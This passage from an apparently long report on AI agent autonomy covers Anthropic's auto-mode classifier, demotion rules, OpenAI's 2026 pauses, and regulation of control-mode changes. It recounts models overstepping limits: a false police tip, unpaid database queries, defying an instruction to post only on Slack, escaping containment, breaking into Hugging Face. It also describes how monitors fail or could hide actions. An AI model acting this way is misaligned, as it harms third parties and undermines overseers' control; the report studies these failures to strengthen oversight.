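Anthropic earns more when customers use its models more, so it benefits if agents stop less often. Vorwerck, writing on the company's site, says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also says users of auto mode on the Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes, though productive programmers may have adopted it sooner.

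Anthropic also designed the comparison, chose what to measure and published only a summary. Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs tested resistance to attacks but didn't compare the classifier with human reviewers. No independent group appears to have repeated Anthropic's comparison, although the method is simple enough to copy. An independent replication with developers working on their own projects would be much stronger evidence than another test by Anthropic.

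### Mistakes that the agent and the classifier share

A second check is most useful if it fails in different cases from the first. Claude Code's agent and its default classifier are both Claude models, so they may misread a request in the same way. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined at launch, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. An overeager agent makes the same mistake when it attempts the action. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier stops the agent from persuading it, but both models can still make the same mistake independently.

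The experiment with 1,053 testers can't measure whether the classifier shares the agent's mistakes, because the researchers, not the agent, chose the dangerous commands. The 52 real actions are a better test. The classifier did somewhat worse on them, but the sample is too small to show that the difference is real.

Using models to check models also calls for caution for a more general reason. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic acknowledged misaligned behaviour by AI systems that were assessing other models in its stock-market filing of 26 October 2026. This broad warning to investors doesn't show that the classifier in Claude Code has behaved this way.

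Adding a human reviewer after the classifier wouldn't necessarily help. The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. If a tester had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company that can't accept the remaining misses would do better to remove the agent's access to whatever it might damage.

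### Moving human attention to plans

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company thinks the 97% suggests that many people approve out of habit. An approval rate alone can't show this, as at the refund desk, and the planted commands are much better evidence.

The 39% is also an ambiguous measure of whether users catch dangerous steps. A programmer may reject a plan because it uses an unfamiliar database or leaves out a test, and still not notice that another step would delete customer records. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't report how often users catch dangerous steps in plans. It could measure this with the method it has already used, by planting a dangerous step in some plans and counting how many users object.

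Reviewing plans is still a sensible use of people's time, because there are far fewer plans than commands and a user can compare a plan with what they wanted. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent normally can't edit the project's source files until the user approves the plan. Auto mode can then handle the individual steps.

However, a plan can't settle what the agent will do when something goes wrong. In one case at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A user who had approved a plan to share the report would have had no reason to expect this. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Plan approval and action checks cover different failures, so approving the plan isn't a reason to drop the later checks.

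Anthropic could instead have asked people only about suspicious actions. At launch, the classifier had a quick first stage that flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower second stage then rechecked the flagged actions. This reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of missed actions to 17%. If users had replaced the second stage, they would have seen roughly a twelfth as many prompts as under full manual approval. But to match the two stages' combined catch rate of 83%, they would have had to stop about 89% of the dangerous actions that reached them (0.83 / 0.934). People might do better with fewer prompts and a larger share of dangerous ones, but they would have to improve from 13.6% to 89%.

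Some customers already reserve human review for certain kinds of actions. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people. In both cases, a person still reviews actions that could have severe effects or are hard to reverse.

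### Unintended actions reported in October

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken several actions on real websites and servers without permission. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these actions into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind a token or fee, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The company says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

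The August experiment left out cases like these. In one of them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an Anthropic researcher was using a model called Claude Mythos 5 for ordinary work. The model found that a state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token, and it used one to query the agency's database without paying. Whether this was acceptable depends on what the agency allows, which is harder to judge than whether a command would delete a database. The 89% catch rate for clearly dangerous commands may not hold for actions like this.

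In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was being tested on randomly chosen web pages on 18 July when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in but didn't mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage, but the police say Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. An organisation that removes human approval because it can review actions afterwards needs to find such mistakes much faster.

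The October cases strengthen the argument for a check outside the agent. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* quotes Anthropic's admission that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, "is not yet sufficient or fully robust on its own". In September Anthropic had argued that safeguards such as those in auto mode would add a layer of defence that its earlier test incidents lacked. That seems right, but after the October cases the company cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations instead of relying on better judgement by a classifier alone. Without that access, a model can't submit a form on a real website even if no other safeguard detects the mistake.

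## Taking autonomy back

Suppose the monthly audit finds that the refund agent now makes errors in 4% of refunds, four times the rate the retailer assumed when it chose the control mode. The retailer could switch the agent off or take back only part of its autonomy. The right response depends on what the retailer knows about the cause.

| Response | The refund agent | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
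| Narrower permissions | Pays up to $50 instead of $100, or no longer handles coffee machines | The errors fall in one class of refunds |
| Restored approval | Prepares every payment, and an employee releases it | The cause is unclear, but reviewers can spot the errors |
| Restricted users | Takes work only from a few trained employees, and customers no longer write to it | The errors come from how people use or exploit it |
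| Suspension | Pays nothing until the retailer has investigated | Reviewers can't spot the errors, or one more would cost too much |
| Withdrawal | Loses its access for good | No affordable repair would make it acceptable |

The table lists the responses roughly from mild to drastic, although a two-day suspension may bother customers less than requiring approvals for six months. The retailer can also combine responses, for example by suspending the agent for coffee machines and lowering its limit for everything else.

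Restoring approval may not be enough to bring errors back down to their earlier level. If the agent makes errors in 4% of refunds and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 1.6% of refunds still go out wrong. That is more than the 1% that went out wrong when the agent was working well and nobody reviewed its refunds. Reviewers would have to catch 75% of the errors to return to 1%.

Suspending the agent stops the losses, but an idle agent builds up no record to judge it by. The retailer can have the agent keep deciding claims without showing its decisions to the employees who handle them, as it did before the launch. The retailer should also write down at the start what would end the suspension, because otherwise a manager frustrated by the backlog will probably end it.

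### Three demotion rules

The schemes that promote agents on evidence also have rules for demoting them. In the Digital Apprentice, the software demotes a skill automatically when

ρ(W) > ρ_demote or u > u_max.

Here ρ(W) is the correction rate in a recent window of outputs, and u measures the system's uncertainty about work unlike what it has seen before. Because u has a limit, an agent can lose autonomy before it makes a mistake, for example when the first claims for garden furniture arrive. To regain the level, the agent has to pass the whole promotion test again, and a person has to reauthorise it.

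The correction rate is as weak a signal for demotion as it is for promotion. Suppose the demotion threshold, ρ_demote, is 4% and the agent makes errors in 5% of refunds. If reviewers catch a fifth of the errors, the correction rate is 1% and the agent keeps its autonomy. If the retailer then retrains its reviewers and they catch nine in ten, the rate rises to 4.5% and the software demotes the agent, though its error rate hasn't changed. The demotion is justified but late, and a manager could easily blame it on the retraining.

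Measured quality can also fall when the agent has not got worse. Weber and Taneja mention that the professional may have changed how they work, or that the scoring criteria may have changed. In those cases, Weber and Taneja would use new examples or a new baseline. They would use rollback and more frequent review when the agent itself has got worse.

Microsoft's network-repair system uses what Malik calls circuit breakers. If the agent fails too often at one category of incident within a set period, the system lowers its autonomy for that category only. If failures rise sharply across all categories, the whole system can fall back to recommending actions for engineers to carry out. Repeated overrides by engineers trigger a review and may lower the agent's autonomy.

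Khan and Kumar K S propose demoting a coding agent when a measure, such as the share of code changes it hands back unchecked, passes its limit in real work or in replays of a fixed set of tasks. But their software only observes, and nobody has yet built the separate program that would enforce the rule.

All three proposals can demote an agent for one kind of work without reducing its autonomy in others. None gives its thresholds, so outsiders can't work out how often it would demote an agent by mistake. Only Malik's is in production use, and he doesn't report how often the breakers have tripped.

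### Why demotion doesn't wait for a person

In all three schemes, software can demote an agent without human approval, while Weber and Taneja require a person to authorise every promotion. The difference makes sense because a mistaken demotion usually does much less harm than a delayed one.

Suppose customers find a trick that makes a fifth of the agent's refunds wrong. At 600 refunds an hour and $40 each, the retailer loses $4,800 an hour. If its managers take an eight-hour day to agree on a demotion, it loses $38,400. Employees could instead approve every refund during those eight hours, which would cost $2,400 for 4,800 reviews and prevent 60% of the loss, or about $23,000. If q is the chance that the alarm is real, d the catch rate, H the loss while people deliberate and C the cost of the reviews, automatic demotion is worthwhile when

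q × d × H > C.

With these figures, acting on the alarm is worthwhile if q exceeds about 10%, so the retailer should act even if the alarm is wrong nearly nine times in ten.

There are reasons beyond cost. A demotion returns the agent to limits that a person has already accepted, whereas a promotion exposes customers to a new risk that someone should be accountable for. A manager who argued for the promotion may also be slow to admit that it was a mistake.

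Automatic demotion can be dangerous if it interrupts an action halfway. An agent that loses its permissions during a network repair could leave a router with only half of its new settings. Demotion should therefore apply to new actions, while the current action either finishes or returns the system to a safe state.

In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule that keeps people involved but puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue after an alarm. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors watch its strongest models during training and tests that involve tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

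The rule prevents the model from carrying on while an unresolved alarm sits in someone's inbox. But OpenAI's target for issuing the alert allows another 30 minutes after the monitors detect the activity, so an agent could still work for up to an hour before anyone stopped it, even if everyone met their targets. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

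### False alarms and repeated switching

The calculation above treats each alarm as a separate event, but frequent false alarms also change how people behave. Employees who are repeatedly called to approve refunds because of false alarms will take the next alarm less seriously. If the mode changes every few weeks, they may lose track of whether a payment needs their approval or will go out automatically.

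The retailer is likely to switch the agent back and forth if it uses the same limit for demoting the agent and restoring its autonomy. Suppose it audits 200 refunds a week and demotes the agent when employees have to correct more than 2% of them. An agent whose true correction rate is 1.5% is good enough to keep its autonomy, but it will exceed the limit in some weeks by chance. The table shows the share of weeks in which each limit would trigger a demotion.

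| True correction rate | Demote above 2% | Demote above 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 72% | 15% |
| 6% | 99% | 85% |

If the retailer used the 2% limit for both demoting the agent and restoring its autonomy, it would demote the good agent by mistake about every six or seven weeks, and usually restore it a week later. If it demoted above 4% and restored autonomy only at 2% or below, it would make that mistake about once in five years. A thermostat uses the same kind of gap, turning a heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C so that it doesn't keep switching on and off at 20°C.

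The gap slows detection. If the true rate doubles to 3%, the retailer would notice in one or two weeks with the 2% limit but would take about seven weeks with the 4% limit. It can use the lower limit as a warning that triggers a larger audit, and keep the higher one for demotion. A single severe error, such as sending a customer's bank details to a stranger, should lead to demotion whatever the rate.

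The Digital Apprentice has separate limits for promotion and demotion, and Weber and Taneja chose a trigger based on rates so that ordinary noise wouldn't cause an agent to be repeatedly promoted and demoted. This protection depends on the gap between the two limits, but they don't give values for either. They also allow overlapping monitoring windows, which reveal problems sooner but make a demotion by chance more likely than the table suggests.

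Their rule for restoring autonomy also has a weakness, because an agent only needs a lower correction rate than it had three windows earlier, which is easy just after a bad spell. If an unlucky week caused the demotion, an ordinary week will look like an improvement even if nobody has repaired anything. The retailer should count every refund audited since the repair, as with a first promotion, and should also require an explanation of what went wrong.

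### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company suspended one of its models and later restored some access. The model can work on a single problem for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI first allowed only limited, monitored internal use.

The model then behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around it. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but it followed a public benchmark's instructions and published them on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the public entry, but other people had already used the method in their own work.

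The tests had missed this partly because persistence takes time to show. In the GitHub case, the model needed about an hour to get past the restriction, so a shorter test would have recorded only failed attempts. Checks on single actions also missed unwanted combinations of steps, the problem Huang described.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and made four changes. It built new evaluations from the incidents, and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in real use. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, which its models had been bad at. It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. Finally, it gave users a better view of what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

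To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

Limited use kept the harm from failures low enough for OpenAI to learn from them, and the retailer could copy its good practice of turning each incident into a test. The evidence that the repair worked is much weaker. OpenAI chose the cases, judged the severity of the misses and decided that access could resume. It doesn't say how many people used the model, how long the pause lasted, how many cases it replayed or what share of bad actions the monitor catches. It also acknowledges that a replay may not produce the same behaviour twice,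 so some of the improvement could be due to chance. The replayed cases all came from known incidents, so they can't show how well the monitor handles new kinds of failure.

One of the misses seems more serious than the "low severity" label suggests. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm only because the machine was already stuck and the command timed out.

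When the monitor raises an alarm, the user decides whether the model continues. This keeps a person in charge, but users want their task finished and will probably get used to clicking "continue" if most alarms are false. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. Nobody outside the company can check this without the monitor's catch rates before and after the change.

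### The pauses of August and September 2026

On the day OpenAI published that account, it was already dealing with a more serious failure. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI began shutting down parts of its research. The new monitoring hadn't necessarily failed, because until then OpenAI had mostly monitored the uses it considered riskiest, not every training run or test that involved tools.

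| Start (2026) | What OpenAI suspended | How work returned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Use of its strongest models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet, and later two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release | One workload at a time, under tighter controls |
| 7 August | Work on Astra, a model then unreleased, that missed stricter security requirements | As each workload met them; many were still paused on 18 August |
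| 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | On 1 October, after tests and repairs, without internet access |

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the summer pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

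OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model before it had proof that the model had critical hacking abilities. It told the news site Axios that it "cannot rule out" such abilities, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's own rules required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Having written those rules in advance made it harder for OpenAI to wait for certainty.

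These were partial suspensions, and the work moved to other models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. This shift may be harmless if the other models are safer. But a retailer that suspends its refund agent should check whether staff have started pasting claims into a general chatbot, which has no payment limits and keeps no log.

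The September pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents reached the live internet in some cases and that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found.

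This was a tougher test than July's replay because the agents could look for failures that nobody had seen before, but OpenAI still judged the result itself. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in its systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

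OpenAI has since built a central stop system called Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, the software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before producing a response. The model stops responding within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests by default. This setting already covered research on the strongest models, and OpenAI was extending it to the rest. The monitor can also order a stop by itself, without the half-hour for human judgement.

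Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It has also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic made this decision independently of any security incident.

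By December, OpenAI was citing the competitive disadvantage of its pause as a reason for common safety standards, since it couldn't know whether other laboratories took comparable precautions. A company that pauses alone has a motive to keep the next pause short, which is one more reason to set the conditions for ending a pause before it begins.

### Why handing control back can fail

Demotion helps only if the people who get the work back can do it. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why they often can't. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to human operators, including taking over when the automation fails. The operators then have to handle unusual problems when they no longer practise even the routine work. They therefore need more training than before automation, even though they have less to do on an ordinary day.

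An operator needs an up-to-date picture of what is happening as well as skill. Bainbridge observed that people who ran industrial processes by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over after an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

Human-factors researchers call this loss of performance the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it using a navigation task that people could partly or wholly hand over to an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. When the system failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide, most likely because they had been following the task passively instead of working through it. People who kept more control lost less awareness, which is an argument for leaving them some real decisions.

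Programmers who supervise coding agents face a similar gap. In the 45 sessions that Khan and Kumar K S recorded, the developer came back 195 times after more than half an hour of inactivity, and half of those periods lasted at least two and a half hours. Each time, the developer had to work out what the agent had done before they could take over.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without. The study compared those done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence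 interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The result fits Bainbridge's argument, but the study can't show that AI caused the drop. It was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of cases after the change, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before the change. The patients or the workload may have been different, but the rate could also have fallen because the doctors had come to depend on the AI.

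Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have looked less carefully because they had got used to software directing their attention. That would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but it would matter just as much if the software failed. The safest reading is that an organisation has to measure how well its staff perform without AI, rather than assume they still do as well as before it arrived.

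### What a workable fallback needs

The refund desk needs employees who still practise handling claims themselves. Suppose ten of them each handle 20 claims a week from start to finish, without seeing the agent's answer. That is 200 of the roughly 24,000 claims in a 40-hour week, or less than 1%. At $3 each, they cost $600. Software should choose the claims at random. If someone later investigates a sample of them, the retailer can measure how well its staff do without the agent and notice if they get worse. Practice matters most for people hired after the agent arrived, because they have no earlier experience of handling claims without it.

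Staff capacity is harder to keep. If 600 refunds come in each hour and one employee can review 120 an hour, restoring approval for every refund takes five reviewers. If handling a claim by hand takes three minutes, a full suspension takes thirty employees. A retailer with six people on the desk could handle 120 claims an hour, leaving 480 waiting. After an eight-hour day, the backlog would be 3,840 claims.

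The retailer can suspend the agent only for the affected products, move trained staff from other departments, or tell customers that refunds will take a week, instead of keeping two dozen people idle in case this happens. It has to choose in advance, because a backlog puts pressure on reviewers to approve quickly, and they will probably catch a smaller share of errors just when the agent is performing worst. Microsoft's global circuit breaker carries the same risk, since it would return every kind of fault to the engineers at once, possibly during a major failure. The agent would still supply diagnoses and suggestions, which would speed up the engineers' work if they were still reliable.

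Staff also need working accounts, a payment form that works without the agent, and a record of what the agent has promised each customer. Permissions tend to lapse when nobody uses them, so the weekly practice claims should go through the same accounts and forms that staff would use in an emergency. The stop control needs the same care, given what TechSpot reported about OpenAI's.

Only a rehearsal can show whether all this works together. The retailer could switch the agent off for an hour at a quiet time, without warning staff, and record how long they take to pay the first claim, how fast the queue grows and how many errors they make. It should then repeat the exercise at a busier time. It should also practise switching the agent back on, since the agent and staff could then both pay the same claim. If staff can't cope for an hour, suspending the agent isn't a real option, so the retailer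 should keep more claims with them from the start, even if the agent's record would justify giving it more autonomy.

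## Changes of control mode that need outside approval

The retailer can raise its refund agent's payment limit without telling anyone outside the company. It has less freedom to change the software that ranks its job applicants, and companies that make medical devices or driverless cars have even less. Giving one of these systems more autonomy can require a new legal assessment, a regulator's authorisation or a different permit.

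### The EU's test for a substantial modification

Suppose the hiring software scores applicants from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads the applications and decides whom to reject. The retailer now wants the software to reject everyone who scores below 30 by itself. Under the AI Act, it first has to ask whether this is a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, goes through the definition in Article 3(23). A change made after a system's release is a substantial modification if

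1. the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and
2. it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

The answer to the first part depends on documents the provider may have written years earlier. If the provider assessed the software both for ranking applicants and for rejecting low scorers, the retailer can switch modes within the limits of that assessment. If it assessed only ranking for a recruiter, the retailer has to go on to the second part.

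The change very probably affects compliance, because Article 14 requires effective human oversight and the retailer is removing the recruiter who provided it. CERRE lists changes to human oversight arrangements among those that can affect compliance. Accuracy matters too, because a score accurate enough to sort applications for reading may be too crude for rejecting people. An application with a score of 29 used to be near the bottom of the recruiter's pile, and now nobody reads it.

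It is less clear whether the intended purpose changes. The Act's list of high-risk uses puts filtering applications and evaluating candidates in the same entry, so the software stays within that entry. CERRE thinks a move from one listed use to another is presumably substantial, but finds an expansion within one use ambiguous. The retailer doesn't have to resolve this, because an effect on compliance is enough to make the change substantial.

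It is also unclear when a change "affects" compliance. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. That is broader than the definition, and read literally it would include much ordinary maintenance. Recitals help interpret a law but don't override its articles.

The test works worst when nobody alters the software. CERRE describes a personnel department that lowers the cut-off for its shortlist through the vendor's own settings, which can change the risk without any new code or training data. The retailer could also leave the ranking tool alone and connect its scores to the program that sends rejection letters. Or a tired recruiter could get into the habit of selecting everyone who scored below 30 and clicking "reject". All three could have the same result for applicants,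 but the recruiter's habit is hard to call a change to the AI system.

A retailer could also move in small steps, rejecting the bottom 1% of applicants this month and 2% the next. CERRE acknowledges the concern that a permissive approach to individual updates could undermine the rules. The definition offers some protection because it is based on what the provider foresaw in the initial assessment. A company that compares each version only with the previous one could miss the cumulative change.

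### The new assessment and its exception

If the change is substantial, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer, here the retailer, will use the modified system. The Digital Omnibus replaced another paragraph of Article 43 but did not change paragraph 4, according to the text on EUR-Lex.

CERRE points to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a company reassessing a modified product needn't repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. The hiring software would need new evidence about wrongful rejections and human oversight, but its cybersecurity tests might still be valid.

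Article 43(4) also contains an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. For example, a provider might let its ranking model learn from recruiters' decisions every week, as long as the model's accuracy stays above a stated minimum for each group of applicants.

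The exception fits a change of control mode poorly, because someone decides to let the software reject people without a recruiter; the software doesn't learn to do it. A provider can still plan for the change, since the definition excludes anything "foreseen or planned" whether or not the system learns. But the level of detail the plan needs isn't settled. A provider that wrote "customers may later automate some decisions" would have foreseen the change without producing any evidence that it was safe.

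A reliable plan would specify the jobs and the range of scores, the largest share of suitable applicants that the software may reject, the test that would measure this, and a way for rejected applicants to reach a person. CERRE notes that providers can choose between a broad initial assessment, which costs them more at the start, and a narrow one, which leaves their customers to pay for reassessment later.

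Providers of hiring tools, though, assess their own systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this procedure, called internal control, applies to most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and does not involve a notified body (an independent assessor that a national authority has designated). A provider of a biometric system needs a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. The Commission may extend outside assessment to hiring tools after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

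So the retailer's change may require a formal assessment but no one's permission. Authorities can investigate afterwards, but by then the software may have rejected thousands of people.

### When the retailer becomes the provider

If the vendor adds automatic rejection to its product, the vendor has to assess the change. If the retailer makes a substantial modification itself, it becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment and the technical documentation. The retailer would then have to explain how the software works, even if it bought the software because it had no engineers.

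The vendor stops being the provider of that modified system but must give the retailer sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the Omnibus amendments. CERRE finds no direct duty on the retailer to notify the original provider of the change, so the vendor may learn of it only when the retailer asks for help.

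Article 25 also applies when someone changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for filtering job applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one.

In one of CERRE's harder examples, personnel staff use the company's general assistant to summarise applications and compare candidates, but make the decisions themselves. It isn't clear whether this is close enough to hiring to make the company a provider. In another, an agent starts screening applicants as one step in a broader task, although nobody deployed it for that purpose. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to this case, because it depends on identifying a person who changed the purpose.

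Official guidance has not yet settled these questions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, cover which systems are high-risk. In June, CERRE was still waiting for the guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities between companies. It urged the Commission not to define routine updates as substantial modifications. CERRE's members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave the series support or input and would benefit from a narrow definition. CERRE says its authors are independent.

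It can also be unclear whether the Act covers a change of control mode in software already in use. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems released before the relevant duties begin (December 2027 for hiring) come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the retailer bought its software in 2026 and removed the recruiter in 2028, its use of the software would change greatly, but the software's "design" arguably wouldn't. The retailer would be wise to keep the recruiter until the vendor confirms in writing that its assessment covers automatic rejection. The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions apply either way.

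### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device usually needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise it before sale, and significant changes can require another application. Repeated applications would be awkward for manufacturers of AI software, who may want to retrain it several times a year. To address this, the FDA uses predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the agency authorises these changes as part of the initial marketing application.

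Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes a plan as having three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact. An illustrative plan for software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy might look like this.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer might write |
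|---|---|
| Modification | Retrain the model to work with a new type of camera |
| Method | Test it on 500 recordings that it has never seen; release it only if it finds at least 95% of growths and raises no more false alarms than the current version |
| Impact assessment | More false alarms could distract doctors, so monitor how often they dismiss an alarm |

If the new version finds 96% of growths and meets the limit on false alarms, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it finds 93%, the manufacturer has to improve it or keep the old version. The manufacturer can't lower the pass mark to 92% and still rely on the plan. The retailer needed the same discipline for its own tests, but here the FDA has seen the pass mark and can hold the manufacturer to it.

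The plans are available for all three main routes to market. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, list these as premarket approval for the riskiest devices, the 510(k) route for devices similar to one already on sale, and De Novo for new kinds of device with lower risks. They note that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the modifications that still need a new submission.

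Changing a device from assisting a clinician to deciding alone would most likely need outside approval. The FDA expects changes made under a predetermined change control plan to keep a device within its intended use. Software that points out a growth for a doctor to examine has a different intended use from software that declares the growth harmless and ends the examination. A manufacturer might get both uses authorised at the outset, or use a plan to extend an autonomous device to a new camera. But it would be risky to assume that a plan for improving detection also covers removing the doctor.

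A plan for one device can also leave out effects on another. In an example from CERRE, a hospital system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses that rating to decide how readily to alert ward staff afterwards. An update to the first system, covered by its change control plan, makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system may now receive ratings outside the range its maker tested. If it then alerts staff less readily about patients who still need close watching, nurses will arrive later, even though nobody has changed the second system.

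### One device that decides and one that assists

Two devices show how much the evidence depends on the control mode. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the images. A family doctor's staff take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in twelve months.

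The main trial compared the software's answers with expert readings for patients at ten primary-care sites. On its own, the software detected about 87% of cases of more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of people without it. About 13 in 100 people with the disease would therefore receive an incorrect negative result, and no clinician would check it that day. The device's autonomy is narrow, though, because it does not treat patients or check for other eye diseases.

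GI Genius, which the FDA authorised in April 2021, marks suspicious areas on the screen during a colonoscopy, and the doctor decides whether each one needs attention. In its trial, doctors found adenomas or cancers in 55.1% of patients when they used the device and 42.0% when they did not. These results are for doctors using the software, who will have ignored some false alarms and found some growths that the software missed.

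The maker of GI Genius couldn't use that result to show that its software would be safe on its own. It would need a new trial in which nobody corrected the software and experts or laboratory results established the right answers. Similarly, evidence that recruiters choose better candidates with the hiring tool's ranking doesn't show how many good candidates the ranking would reject by itself.

### California's three permits

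California requires a separate permit to remove the human driver from a self-driving car. A company first gets a permit to test its cars with a safety driver, who can take over at any moment. It then needs a second permit to test without a driver and a third to deploy the cars to the public. To charge passengers, it also needs permission from a different agency, the California Public Utilities Commission.

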